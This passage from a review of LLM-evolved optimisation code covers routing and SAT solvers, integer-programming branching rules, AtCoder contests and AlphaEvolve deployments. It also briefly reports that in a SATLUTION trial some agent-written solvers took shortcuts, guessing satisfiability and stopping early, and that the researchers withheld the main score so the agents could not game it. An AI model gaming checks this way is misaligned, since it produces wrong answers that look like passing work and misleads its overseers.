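| Flanders2 | 4,373,244 (December 2023) | 4,364,275 | 0.21% | about 0.25% |

A 0.25 per cent improvement on the older Brussels2 record would give a length of about 344,600, yet CVRPLib accepted 344,810 as an improvement nine months later. Either nobody had submitted the AILS-AHD solution, Xie and colleagues measured against older, longer solutions, or their percentages are only rough.

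Their reference values for the smaller instances were out of date. They list 65,940 as the best-known length for an instance with 383 customers, but CVRPLib had recorded 65,928 in June 2021. Unmodified AILS-II also beat at least four of the "best-known" values in their table. They claim an additional record on the smaller instances, with a length of 72,353 compared with 72,355 in their list. This is weak evidence unless someone checks it against the official value at the time.

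Even a genuine record might not be due to the evolved rule. AILS-II was already strong on these instances, and Xie and colleagues used only EN for the longest runs. To credit the rule, they would have to run the unmodified solver as many times and for as long.

### Evolved parts in a large search for records

A more informative record attempt ran several versions of AILS-II side by side. In January 2026, CVRPLib opened a 30-day competition for the best solutions to 100 new instances with up to 10,000 customers. *A Three-Tier Cooperative Search Framework with LLM-Evolved Components* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry, from Huawei and City University of Hong Kong. The entry combined 17 solver variants that exchanged solutions through a shared database. Four of the variants contained parts evolved with EoH and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

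The team trained these parts for the late stage of a long search. AILS-II first ran for five days on each training instance. Each candidate then had one hour to improve the resulting solution, which was already excellent, and was scored on its progress. Training each part took about 200 candidates.

This produced three kinds of component. Of the two new acceptance rules, one allows more bad changes when the search is stuck and fewer when it is improving, and the other alternates between strict and permissive phases. A new rule for adjusting ω normally makes small corrections, but makes large ones after long stagnation. A new removal rule starts with one customer and removes its neighbours alternately forwards and backwards along the route, then takes customers from other routes if it needs more. These changes are more substantial than those in AILS-AHD, but each adapts a familiar idea. The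 names of the acceptance rules refer to threshold accepting and strategic oscillation, both established metaheuristics, and an earlier routing method also removed strings of neighbouring customers.

An and colleagues report the share of improvements from each variant in six periods:

| Days | Most productive variant | Its share | Best variant with an evolved part | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
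| 0–2 | evolved acceptance rule for large instances | 28.7% | the same | 28.7% |
| 3–6 | standard HGS | 48.3% | evolved ω adjustment | 3.5% |
| 7–12 | standard HGS | 38.4% | evolved removal rule | 15.1% |
| 13–18 | standard AILS-II, restarted daily | 44.0% | evolved removal rule | 8.7% |
| 19–24 | evolved removal rule | 32.1% | the same | 32.1% |
| 25–30 | AILS-II with a stricter acceptance setting | 16.2% | evolved removal rule | 7.8% |

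The shares in each period do not add up to 100 per cent, so they are only a rough guide. They also depend on how much computing time each variant received and which solutions it started from. Still, the evolved parts were clearly useful at the start and again in the fourth week, while unmodified solvers contributed most in between.

An and colleagues finished with the best-known solution on 51 of the 100 instances. Their runs used up to 42,600 processor-days (about 117 processor-years), so the records reflect computing power and coordination as much as the evolved code. Some of the records were soon beaten. In November 2026 alone, other people improved the records for five of the 100 instances.

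### Changing HGS with PyVRP+

*PyVRP+* (Malik, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) evolves parts of PyVRP, an open-source implementation of HGS, the other leading family of routing solvers. PyVRP keeps a population of solutions, combines two at a time, improves the result by local search and decides which solutions survive. The evolved code replaces core components of this process, including the selection of parents and survivors and the penalties for breaking constraints.

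Before the search starts, the language model receives a list of the component's common failures, known remedies and pitfalls specific to routing. For each new version, it diagnoses the weaknesses of two parent programs, writes code based on a hypothesis, and then explains the code's limitations in comments. Because the model is given known remedies, much of the gain probably comes from applying published ideas to a new place in the solver, which can be valuable but is less demanding than inventing them.

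In the best cases, Malik and colleagues report solutions 2.70 per cent better than those of the original solver and running times more than 45 per cent shorter on difficult routing variants. But PyVRP's *Benchmarks* gives the standard solver an average gap to the best known solutions of only 0.25 per cent on capacitated routing in November 2024. On the four other variants listed, including routing with delivery time windows and several depots, the gap is between 0.45 and 1.01 per cent. A solver with a gap of 1 per cent could improve by 2.7 per cent only by beating the best known solutions by a wide margin. The 2.70 per cent gain therefore probably comes from a less developed variant, a difficult set of instances or a short time limit. It would then be useful to people with such problems, but it would not be an advance on the capacitated problem, where most of the expert effort has gone.

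### Whole satisfiability solvers: SATLUTION

A satisfiability (SAT) solver looks for true/false values that make every clause of a logical formula true. For example, the clauses might be "not A or B", "not A or C" and "not B or not C". If the solver tries A = true, the first clause forces B to be true and the second forces C to be true, which violates the third. The solver can then add the clause "not A", so that it never tries A = true again, and continue with A = false. Setting B to false as well satisfies every clause. Engineers use such solvers to check chip designs and software, and the formulas may have millions of clauses.

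Most leading solvers follow this pattern of guessing, deriving consequences and learning from conflicts. Their speed depends on heuristics for which variable to try next, which learned clauses to keep and when to restart the search. A poor routing heuristic only makes the route longer, but a wrong answer about satisfiability is unacceptable. Solvers therefore have to supply either the satisfying values or a proof that none exist, and a separate program can check either one.

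Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, let language-model agents edit complete solvers of this kind. Their system, SATLUTION, started from five programs from the 2024 SAT Competition. One Claude model planned each change and another wrote the code, across hundreds of files. Every new version went through the following steps:

1. The system compiled the solver and ran it on 115 simple formulas to catch crashes and obvious errors.
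2. It ran the solver on harder formulas with known answers, and checked every satisfying assignment and every proof of unsatisfiability.
3. If the solver passed, it ran on all 400 formulas from the 2024 competition, using a cluster of 800 processor nodes. This took about an hour.
4. The agents received the results, including the numbers of formulas solved within various time limits, and planned the next version.

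The main score was PAR-2, the average running time with each unsolved formula counted as twice the 5,000-second limit. Yu and colleagues withheld it from the agents until after cycle 33 because they feared the agents would improve the score without improving the solver more broadly. The early feedback focused on the total number of solved formulas, and the solvers improved mainly on unsatisfiable ones. PAR-2 shifted the emphasis to solving satisfiable formulas faster.

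In a preliminary 20-cycle trial without the initial human-written rules, 7 versions failed and 8 were significantly slower. Some took shortcuts, guessing that a formula was satisfiable and stopping early. The rules explained basic SAT techniques, prohibited such shortcuts and required a written hypothesis for each change. The agents could add new rules after failures. In the main 70-cycle experiment, 11 versions still crashed on some formulas and 4 failed the correctness checks, but the system detected and discarded them.

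#### Results on the 2025 formulas

The search used no formulas from the 2025 competition, so they make a fair test of generality. Yu and colleagues ran them on their own computers:

| Solver | Formulas solved |
|---|---|
| Best three SATLUTION versions | 347, 345 and 344 |
| Official 2025 winner | 334 |
| Official runner-up | 331 |

SATLUTION did not take part in the 2025 competition. Yu and colleagues reran the official entries on the same machines as their own solvers, and the winner solved 334 formulas, up from 327 in the official results. Because faster hardware helped all the solvers, SATLUTION's lead of 13 formulas in the rerun is a better measure than its lead over the official total. If the team chose its three best versions by their 2025 results, that selection will have exaggerated the lead, though the versions' similar scores suggest that the effect is small.

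The solvers also beat the 2025 winner on the 2024 formulas, but that says much less because those formulas had guided all 70 cycles.

Solving 13 more formulas than the official winner is the strongest evidence so far that language models can improve a top solver. The result passes the strength test on new instances, and incorrect answers cannot explain it. However, people chose the five starting solvers and wrote the initial rules and the evaluation software. Much of the rapid progress in the first five to ten cycles came from combining the starting solvers' existing strengths.

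#### What changed in the code

The evolved solvers contain more than 10,000 additional lines of code. Many of the changes use a "bandit", a procedure that tries several options and gradually favours those that have worked best. SATLUTION used bandits to choose learned clauses and to guide clause vivification, which tests whether a clause can be shortened. It also added code to detect symmetries in a formula, better measures of which decisions are useful, and a more compact clause index that saves memory.

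Several of these ideas came from the starting programs. One of the five already included the symmetry detection, and two had bandits in their names (MAB means "multi-armed bandit"). The method for updating the measures of usefulness resembles Adam, a standard method for training neural networks. SATLUTION's contribution was to transfer and combine known techniques and make them work together in a large program without breaking it. That is considerable engineering, but the code has not yet provided a principle that specialists could apply elsewhere.

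Yu and colleagues did not remove the changes one at a time to measure their effects, because the changes are too entangled. It is therefore unclear whether most of the gain came from a few good ideas or from hundreds of small adjustments.

AutoSAT and its successor AutoModSAT, by Yiwen Sun and colleagues, use a language model to rewrite only selected heuristic functions in a SAT solver, leaving the rest of the program fixed. Yu and colleagues place this work on the same scale as AlphaEvolve's, far below that of a whole repository. The restriction rules out changes that affect many parts of the solver, such as a new way of storing clauses. However, it makes it much easier to test whether a particular function caused an improvement, and it limits how much of the program a faulty function can damage.

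### Branching rules for integer programs

Integer programming covers many planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Solvers first ignore that requirement, which makes the problem much easier. If the answer includes 2.5 trucks, for example, they split the problem into one case with at most 2 trucks and another with at least 3. They repeat this for other fractional values and drop any case that cannot improve on the best solution found so far. This method, called branch and bound, ends with a proof that the solution is optimal.

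A branching rule decides which variable with a fractional value to split on next. A good choice can greatly reduce the number of cases, but finding it takes time. *LLM4Branch* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) evolved rules that score each candidate variable, starting from a rule that chooses at random. The language model writes a short formula using at most 10 of the variable's 91 features, and a numerical optimiser then adjusts the formula's constants by running the solver on a few instances. This avoids using model calls to adjust constants, a kind of change that made up many of the edits in the evolutionary runs that Pelleriti and colleagues analysed.

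The standard for comparison is reliability pseudocost branching, the default rule of the open-source solver SCIP. It tests some candidate splits directly and, once it has enough experience with a variable, estimates their effect from earlier results. Symb4CO is an earlier system that also searches for formulas, but without a language model. The table gives average solving times in seconds for set covering, the problem of choosing the cheapest collection of sets that together contain every required element:

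| Branching rule | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCIP's default | 5.67 | 53.83 | 982.84 |
| Symb4CO | 3.37 | 45.50 | 1,086.45 |
| LLM4Branch | 3.21 | 37.64 | 952.92 |
| Neural network on a graphics processor | 3.25 | 34.38 | 847.09 |

LLM4Branch was 43 per cent faster than the default rule on easy instances and 30 per cent faster on medium ones, but only 3 per cent faster on hard ones, where users have the most to gain. On the hard set, it completed 61 runs and the default rule completed 60.

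On easy instances, the evolved rule explored 166 cases on average and SCIP's default only 55, yet the evolved rule finished sooner because each decision took so little time. On medium instances it still needed slightly more cases, so its main advantage there is that it approximates good branching quickly, rather than making better choices.

The formula is new, but Hou and colleagues took the 91 features from earlier work on machine learning for branching, where specialists had already decided which properties of a variable might matter. The search found a compact way to combine some of them. The comparison with Symb4CO best measures what the language model added, since both systems produce formulas that take little compute and run on ordinary processors. LLM4Branch was 5, 17 and 12 per cent faster than Symb4CO on the three sets.

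### Equal running time, unequal tuning

In the routing and SAT comparisons, the evolved and original solvers had the same time for each instance but not the same opportunity to be adapted to the benchmark beforehand.

AILS-AHD took 7.8 processor-hours to evaluate one removal rule fully, running it on ten instances with two random seeds each. A search with 1,000 candidates could therefore need up to 7,800 processor-hours. Xie and colleagues reduced this by stopping poor candidates early and by asking GPT-4o which ones deserved testing. Asking GPT-4o probably did more harm than good. With three votes per candidate, its judgement was correct 61 per cent of the time, but testing every candidate would have been correct more often, since 69 per cent of them deserved testing.

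SATLUTION's 70 cycles on 400 formulas could have used up to about 39,000 processor-hours at the 5,000-second limit. An equivalent control would use the same processor time to tune the settings of one of the starting solvers with a conventional program such as irace. Neither the AILS-AHD nor the SATLUTION comparison includes this control. It might well remove AILS-AHD's whole advantage, because the evolved rules amount to a change in one proportion. It seems less likely to remove SATLUTION's, because its best versions include techniques that no single starting solver had.

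The existing solvers have advantages too, because the people who built them spent years choosing rules and settings by their performance on public benchmarks, and entrants to the 2025 SAT Competition could also study the 2024 formulas. Nobody has counted the hours they spent on this. LLM4Branch has a more specific advantage over SCIP's default, because Hou and colleagues fitted their formula to particular families of instances, whereas the default has to work on every kind of integer program. A fairer test would also tune SCIP's own settings on those instances.

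## Contests against human experts

Researchers who build a new solver usually also choose the baseline, the test instances and how much each side is tuned. They control much less in a live contest. Outsiders set a problem that no contestant has seen, so nobody can tune a system to it beforehand. Everyone has the same deadline, and the organisers run the programs and publish the ranking. The human experts are also a strong baseline, because they are trying to win.

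### How AtCoder's contests work

Most of the evidence comes from programming contests run by AtCoder, a Japanese company. According to *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025), AtCoder holds 10 to 18 heuristic contests (AHCs) a year, each with around 1,000 entrants and one new optimisation problem. An example in Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* is to pick 50 of 1,000 delivery orders and find a short route for them.

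Contestants write a complete program that usually has 2 to 10 seconds to run on each instance. They receive a scorer and a generator of practice instances, and each submission is scored on 50 to 300 hidden instances. Short contests last about four hours and long ones one or two weeks. After a long contest, AtCoder ranks the programs on a new and larger set of hidden instances. In a short contest, the last leaderboard is the final result, so contestants who submit often can gain a little from the winner's curse, because the best of many scores tends to be partly luck.

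### ALE-Agent's method and first contests

Sakana AI, the company behind ShinkaEvolve, built ALE-Agent for these contests. It is a form of code evolution without a skeleton, so the language model writes whole programs. The version of early 2025 used Gemini 2.5 Pro with two additions:

- The prompts explain standard techniques such as simulated annealing, including how to choose the moves and how to make the code fast.
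- The agent always continues from the most promising program so far, but it requests several new versions of that program at once, which makes it less likely to abandon a good approach too early.

Imajuku and colleagues tested the additions on ten past problems. AtCoder converts a contestant's rank into a "performance" score, normally between 0 and 3,500, and the human average is about 1,260.

| Version of ALE-Agent | Short contests | Long contests | All ten | Cost per problem |
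|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1,121 | 1,213 | 1,167 | $8 |
| With expert knowledge in the prompts | 1,448 | 1,079 | 1,264 | $11 |
| With expert knowledge and wider search | 2,285 | 1,474 | 1,879 | $100 |

An average of 1,879 would put a person in the top 7 per cent. Most of the gain came with the wider search, which cost nine times as much and produced about 1,000 programs per problem. The experiment had no control that spent $100 on independent samples, so the number of programs may matter more than how the agent searches through them. Results on long contests were weaker partly because every run stopped after four hours, while people had a week or more.

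A model tested on past problems may have seen solutions during training. Imajuku and colleagues found no drop in performance on contests held after the models' training data ended, and a contest organiser who read 12 high-scoring AI programs found no sign of copying. Live contests remove this risk, and ALE-Agent entered two in the spring of 2025 with AtCoder's permission. It came 154th in AHC046 and, on 18 May, 21st of more than 1,000 in AHC047.

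According to Sakana AI, ALE-Agent climbed from 82nd to 21st place in AHC047 by giving simulated annealing a wider range of moves. It also used a statistical approximation to calculate scores faster. Human experts make the same kinds of improvement, but a person might revise a program a dozen times in four hours, while ALE-Agent generates hundreds or thousands of candidates. The agent sometimes failed to fix bugs, repeatedly exceeded the time limit, and kept refining code that hardly affected the score.

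AI systems can look better on past contests than they would in live ones. Wizwand's *Heuristic Competitive Programming on AtCoder Heuristic Contest 039*, a table of published results, lists scores that would have placed ALE-Agent fifth and ShinkaEvolve second. By April 2026, two newer systems, SimpleTES and TTT-Discover, had beaten the human winner's score by less than 0.1 per cent. But the winner had to stop at the deadline, and Imajuku and colleagues note that people also often beat the best contest score when they keep working afterwards.

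### Second place in the 2025 world finals

AtCoder invites its best contestants to annual finals in Tokyo. The heuristic final of July 2025 had one problem and lasted ten hours. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic*, contestants had to wait five minutes between submissions, which allowed each of them about 120, and AtCoder ranked their last submissions on instances not used for the provisional scores.

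OpenAI sponsored the event and entered a model. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the model worked without human help for the full ten hours. It led for most of that time, but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee, overtook it near the end. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025) gives the final scores as 1,812,272,558,909 points for Dębiak and 1,654,675,725,406 for the model, a lead of 9.5 per cent. That percentage depends on how this problem awarded points, so it can't be read like an optimality gap. Every other finalist finished behind the model.

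OpenAI did not disclose which model it used, although heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) describes it as comparable to o3. All contestants reportedly worked on identical hardware from AtCoder, though this presumably excludes the computers that ran the language model. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much computing power the model used or how it searched for better programs.

### A game about apples: AHC058

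ALE-Agent won a contest for the first time on 14 December 2025. Sakana AI's *First AI Agent to Win a Competitive Optimization Programming Contest* reports that the agent finished ahead of all 804 human participants in the four-hour AHC058 and cost about $1,300 to run.

The task resembles computer games in which the player buys machines that make more machines. The aim is to have as many apples as possible after 500 turns. There are ten kinds of machine, each with four levels. Level-0 machines make apples, level-1 machines make level-0 machines of the same kind, and so on up to level 3. Each turn, the player can spend apples to upgrade one machine. Prices vary widely, and each upgrade raises the price of the next one for that machine.

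A simplified version shows why timing matters. Suppose every machine makes one item per turn, and new machines start working on the next turn. With n turns left, a single machine of level i then leads to "n choose i + 1" apples, the number of ways to pick i + 1 turns out of n:

| Turns left | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 120 | 210 |
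| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 3,921,225 |

High levels are worth far more early in the game than later, and nothing at the very end. In the real game the player can't afford them at first and has to use the earnings from cheaper kinds of machine to buy better ones. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the contests at AtCoder, considers the choice of kinds the core of the problem. Ordinary local search handles this choice badly because it changes one purchase at a time, which rarely moves a plan from one kind of machine to another. A half-changed plan is usually worse than either complete one.

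Hiroomi Nochide, a professional in the field and one of the world's top contestants, set the problem under the name itigo. His official commentary, *AHC 058 解説* (itigo, 2025), compares several of his own solutions. A greedy rule, which always buys whatever looks best at the moment, would have come 680th. Simulated annealing on the order of purchases would have come 46th. It worked well for timing upgrades but poorly for choosing which kind of machine to favour, so he suggests combining it with a greedy method. His best solution would have come 5th.

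ALE-Agent's program also combines the two:

1. A greedy rule with adjustable settings and some randomness builds many different starting plans. It uses what Sakana AI calls "virtual power", which gives a machine some value before it can do anything useful. A rule that counted only current production would see no point in buying a machine whose products are still idle.
2. Simulated annealing then improves a plan through small changes, such as replacing one purchase or swapping two.
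3. Three additional moves rebuild a large part of the plan with the greedy rule, so the search can switch to a different kind of machine in one step.
4. Precomputed tables and a fast simulation of the game let the program try many more plans within the time limit.

Sakana AI calls this a novel algorithm and credits the agent with original scientific discovery. The setters' reactions partly support that. Nochide had expected the problem to be hard for language models and had not anticipated the annealing method, and Iwata said the agent had gone beyond the expected solution for the first time. But the large moves follow the same principle as large neighbourhood search, and the runner-up, a human called yosupo, also used large moves. Three people also did better than Nochide's best solution would have, and he thought humans were still ahead in the greedy part. Like people's winning entries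 in these contests, the program is probably best described as a skilful new combination of known ideas, produced under time pressure.

The agent had changed since May. It now wrote several programs in parallel, summarised the lessons from their results, and used the summaries in later prompts, much as ReEvo uses its reflections. In four hours it made 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro, or about 20 a minute. It submitted nothing for the first two hours, and its first submission took first place on the leaderboard. Sakana AI suspects that the summaries, the number of calls and the expert knowledge in the prompts were all important, but has not tested them separately. So a published form of code evolution beat a large field of experts, but it is unclear how much the evolution added to two very capable models.

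One win is also a small sample. Over all its contests, ALE-Agent's rating after AHC058 was 2,592, which placed it 66th among active users. That rating may overstate its ability, because AtCoder's system rewards high results without penalising low ones. In the *ALE-Bench* experiments, OpenAI's o4-mini had a rating in the top 12 per cent of users, but its average performance was only in the top 22 per cent. It did extremely well on a few problems and was mediocre on many others.

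### The 2026 world finals

For its July 2026 finals, AtCoder arranged an official match between the finalists and an OpenAI system. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* offered 600,000 yen on top of the first prize to anyone who won the contest and beat the AI. The contest ran over two days, with no submissions allowed between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. The break let people sleep, but the rule alone would not stop a computer from running overnight.

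The field was very strong. The twelve people profiled in AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* had ratings from 2,904 to 3,332, all far above ALE-Agent's. They included yosupo and the best-placed human after Dębiak in 2025. One of the twelve gave his aim as "Not letting AI win". Dębiak, the only person to beat OpenAI's model the year before, did not compete.

A year after OpenAI's narrow defeat, the organisers chose a problem meant to suit humans. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), OpenAI's system won by so much that Dębiak said it had "completely demolished" the human finalists. He guessed that people would need at least a few more days of work to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

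The next day, the system also won the algorithm division, where programs must compute exact answers. It solved all five problems, and no human contestant solved more than three. Little is known about the method. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the broadcast that the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small harness (the program around the model) for using more computing power during the contest. It had no internet access.

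He was speaking about the algorithm division, and the heuristic entry may have worked differently. Even if it used the same kind of harness, such a harness could generate many independent programs and pick the best, evolve them, or let the model work on one program for longer. OpenAI's win is therefore very good evidence that AI can write better heuristics than top experts by a deadline, but it can't be counted as a success for code evolution.

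*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) is a published counterpart from exact-answer contests. It describes GenCorrect, which repeatedly generates varied solutions, evaluates them and refines them. On the problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, GenCorrect raised a small model's score from 291 to 468 points. During the 2026 Olympiad, a larger system scored 535.4 out of 600 under the contestants' time and submission limits, against 498.27 for the best human. These results support the view that search still adds a lot to a trained model, although a problem with a correct answer gives the search a clearer target than an open-ended optimisation problem does.

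### Ready-made tasks and unequal effort

Every submitted program gets the same few seconds per instance, but the effort behind the programs is not equal. ALE-Agent's run cost $1,300, or $325 an hour. A company could easily justify that for an important problem, but it paid for far more experiments than any person could run. OpenAI has not published its costs. Some of the lead comes from the number of attempts, which matters little to someone who only wants the best program by the evening, but more to the claim that a system has better insight than an expert.

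AtCoder also forbids ordinary entrants from using generative AI in some ways, so the results don't measure how an expert working with such a system would compare with the system alone. In research, it is more common for an expert to work with the system.

The larger difference from research is how much work AtCoder does in advance. Its staff choose a problem on which a contestant can make progress in hours or days, define the score, write the scorer and supply practice instances from the same generator as the hidden ones. The AI systems did everything after that, including choosing the overall algorithm, which is considerably more than filling in one function of a skeleton. But they never had to find out what a customer wanted, or notice that a score rewarded the wrong thing.

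Contest problems are new and have no literature, so the contests compare AI with experts who have just seen the problem, not with methods that specialists have refined for years. Because the hidden instances come from a known generator, the contests also don't test whether a program works on other kinds of data.

### The SAT Competition's AI sub-tracks

The annual SAT Competition avoids several of these limits. Satisfiability is an old and heavily studied problem, entrants can develop their solvers for as long as they like, and the organisers test them on hundreds of formulas of many kinds. SATLUTION's solvers beat the 2025 winner, but only in tests its designers ran after the event.

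According to *Competition Tracks*, the 2026 SAT Competition has separate sub-tracks for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers. These entries face the same limits, proof requirements and PAR-2 ranking as other solvers. They can't win the regular prizes, but the best AI-generated and the best AI-tuned solver in each track receive their own awards. Because only the prizes are separate, an AI entry's score could still be compared directly with the winner's.

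SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a research group that took part, gives the leading results from July:

| Track | Winning or only qualified solver | Time limit per formula | Formulas solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main, one core | satsuma-iter+kissat | 5,000 seconds | 276 |
| Parallel, 32 cores | mallob-quick | 1,000 seconds | 300 |
| Cloud, 800 cores | mallob-quick | 200 seconds | 301 |

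Searches up to early December 2026 found no results for the AI sub-tracks, so there is no AI figure to compare with the main winner's 276. SATLUTION's total is for the 2025 formulas, so it can't be used instead.

If the results become available, the code that each entry started from will matter as much as its score. The names of the main-track winner's parts suggest that it uses Satsuma, a tool that removes symmetries from a formula, and Kissat, an established solver by Armin Biere. The competition gave Biere a special award in 2026 because, as the University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals* records, many winners have been based on his open-source solvers. An AI-generated solver could start from the same code, in which case much of its strength would come from Biere's work.

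## Use in data centres, chips and computer-systems research

Contest problems come with a scoring program, but engineers at a company have to decide what to improve and how to measure it, and the evolved code then has to handle whatever work comes in. Google had evolved code running in its data centres by May 2024. Nearly all the evidence from real operations comes from Google and its customers. University researchers have mostly tested evolved code in simulators, but they have published more of their failures.

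### Three changes at Google

When Novikov and colleagues announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, they described several changes to Google's own systems, three of them in some detail.

The first is a scheduling rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The task resembles online bin packing, except that each item has several sizes, such as processor time and memory. A machine with plenty of free memory but no free processor can't take another job, so the memory is wasted. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the evolved function scores how well each machine suits a job, much as the packing rules score bins. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity worldwide. They also describe the rule as simple and readable, so engineers can predict and debug its behaviour. Herrmann and Pallez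 found this difficult with FunSearch's c14.

The second is a faster kernel, a small routine that runs very often on the chips that train Google's Gemini models. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller blocks. This made the kernel 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. These figures are consistent if the kernel had taken up about 5 per cent of training time. A routine that runs 23 per cent faster takes about 81 per cent of its former time, and saving 19 per cent of 5 per cent is about 1 per cent. Novikov and colleagues report that such work used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

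The third is a change to an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chip, the TPU. AlphaEvolve rewrote part of the circuit's description to remove unnecessary bits, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip.

Google checked all three results itself. The circuit change had to pass verification that it still computed the same function, so its correctness is well supported, but the announcement gives no figure for the area or power it saves. Outsiders can't repeat the scheduling and training measurements without access to Google's data centres and models. The scheduling rule had been in use for over a year by the time of the announcement, which makes a mistake or a short-lived gain less likely.

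### Later results and the commercial release

In May 2026 Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing TPUs. They also reported that it had taken two days to find better rules for deciding which data to drop from a cache (a small, fast memory), when earlier work of this kind had taken people months. In Spanner, one of Google's databases, an evolved rule for merging stored files reduced the amount of data physically written for each unit a user asks to store, known as "write amplification", by 20 per cent.

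Among AlphaEvolve's customers, the payments company Klarna reported doubling the training speed of one of its largest models, and the chemistry software company Schrödinger reported speeding up its models of molecular forces about fourfold. AlphaEvolve also improved a neural network for electricity grids, raising the share of cases in which it found workable power flows from 14 per cent to over 88 per cent. Google DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli makes clear that this result comes from simulations, and no grid operator has been named as using it.

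Among the customer results, FM Logistic's is the closest to the problems in earlier sections. Google reports that AlphaEvolve improved routing efficiency by 10.4 per cent over "heavily optimized" earlier solutions, saving over 15,000 kilometres a year. If both figures refer to the same distance, the original routes totalled about 144,000 kilometres a year, or 400 a day. Leading solvers usually come within about 1 per cent of the best-known solutions on much larger problems. The size of the gain therefore suggests that the earlier routes were far from optimal, or that AlphaEvolve changed more than the order of the stops. In either case, the result is weak evidence on whether AlphaEvolve can beat the best routing methods.

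*AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) introduced a private preview of AlphaEvolve for Google's cloud customers in December 2025. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) announced its general release on 9 July 2026. Google names BASF, JetBrains and Kinaxis among the early users and describes their problems as "previously intractable", but its release note gives no figures for them.

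### Successes without a count of attempts

Deployment is a demanding test of usefulness. Engineers have to maintain the code and can remove it if it causes trouble, and a scheduling rule that wasted capacity would cost Google a lot of money. The rule also has to schedule new jobs every day, so it can't stay in use just by fitting a fixed set of training instances.

Deployments do not show how often the method works. Companies announce their successes, and Google, which now sells AlphaEvolve, has a commercial reason to do so. Fifteen published gains could come from 20 projects or from 500. The announcements also compare the evolved code with whatever the company used before, which may not have been close to the best published method. They rarely separate the contribution of the search from that of the engineers, who might have found a similar improvement if asked to spend a month on the same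 code.

Google could answer much of this by publishing how many searches its teams started and by running the old and new rules side by side on randomly chosen groups of machines. Until a company does so, the production results are good evidence that evolved code can be worth using at large scale, but only weak evidence of how often searches typically succeed.

### Four problems from systems research

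Academic work on computer systems provides some of the missing detail. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, applied code evolution to 11 problems in networks, databases and AI infrastructure. They are based at the University of California, Berkeley, and mainly used OpenEvolve, the open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve. They describe four of the problems in detail, two of which come in two versions:

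| Problem | Human baseline | Gain | Search time | Cost of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap cloud machines, one region | Uniform Progress (2024) | 7% higher savings | 5 hours | under $20 |
| Cheap cloud machines, several regions | the team's own extension of Uniform Progress | 26% lower cost | 1 hour | up to $5 |
| Expert placement | unpublished code from a leading AI lab | 5 times as fast, same balance | 5 hours | under $10 |
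| SQL query ordering | GGR (2025) | 3 times as fast, similar quality | 1 hour | under $7 |
| Transaction scheduling, online | Shortest Makespan First (2024) | none | under 2 hours | under $20 |
| Transaction scheduling, offline | Shortest Makespan First (2024) | 34% shorter schedules | under 2 hours | under $20 |

The gains are approximate. A summary table in the same paper lists gains of a factor of 2 for expert placement, a factor of 3.9 for SQL and 20 per cent for offline transactions. The times and costs exclude the researchers' work on prompts and scorers, which typically took a few hours to a few days.

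#### Spot instances

Cloud providers rent out spare machines, called spot instances, at 60 to 90 per cent below the normal price, but can take them back at any moment. The problem is to finish a job by its deadline as cheaply as possible. Uniform Progress, a policy whose paper won an outstanding-paper award, keeps the job at a steady pace. A job that needs 10 hours of computing within 20 hours should have completed 4 hours' worth after 8. When the job falls behind, the policy takes any machine available, including a spot instance that the provider may take back within minutes. Each switch takes set-up time, so the job can keep switching and hardly advance.

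The evolved policy tracks the recent availability of spot instances. If they look unreliable and there is time to spare, it waits. If time runs short, it moves to a normal machine and stays there until it has rebuilt a safety margin. A specialist could use this idea without the code, so the result is more interesting than most of the routing rules in earlier sections. The 7 per cent figure is slightly biased towards the evolved policy, because the final test included the 30 per cent of usage records used to guide the search.

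The larger gain, on the multi-region version of the problem, comes from a weaker comparison. Nobody had published a policy for that version, so Cheng and colleagues made a baseline by extending Uniform Progress to try the regions in turn. The evolved policy looks for cheaper regions only when the job isn't urgent.

#### Expert placement

Some language models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Heavily used experts can overload the graphics processors (GPUs) that hold them, so the software regularly copies experts and rearranges them across the GPUs. A simple method sorts the experts by load and assigns each to the least busy GPU. An open-source version from the Chinese company DeepSeek took about 540 milliseconds.

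The evolved program uses a zigzag instead. Suppose eight experts have loads of 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The first four go to processors 1 to 4, and the next four go to processors 4 to 1, so every processor has a load of 9. Because the pattern is fixed in advance, the computer can place all the experts in one operation instead of looping through them. The whole procedure took 3.7 milliseconds.

The AI lab's unpublished code already used a zigzag and took 19.6 milliseconds. The language models had probably never seen that code, so they seem to have rediscovered the zigzag independently and written a faster implementation. The balance did not improve, and with all three programs the busiest processor still had about one and a half times the average load.

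#### SQL queries

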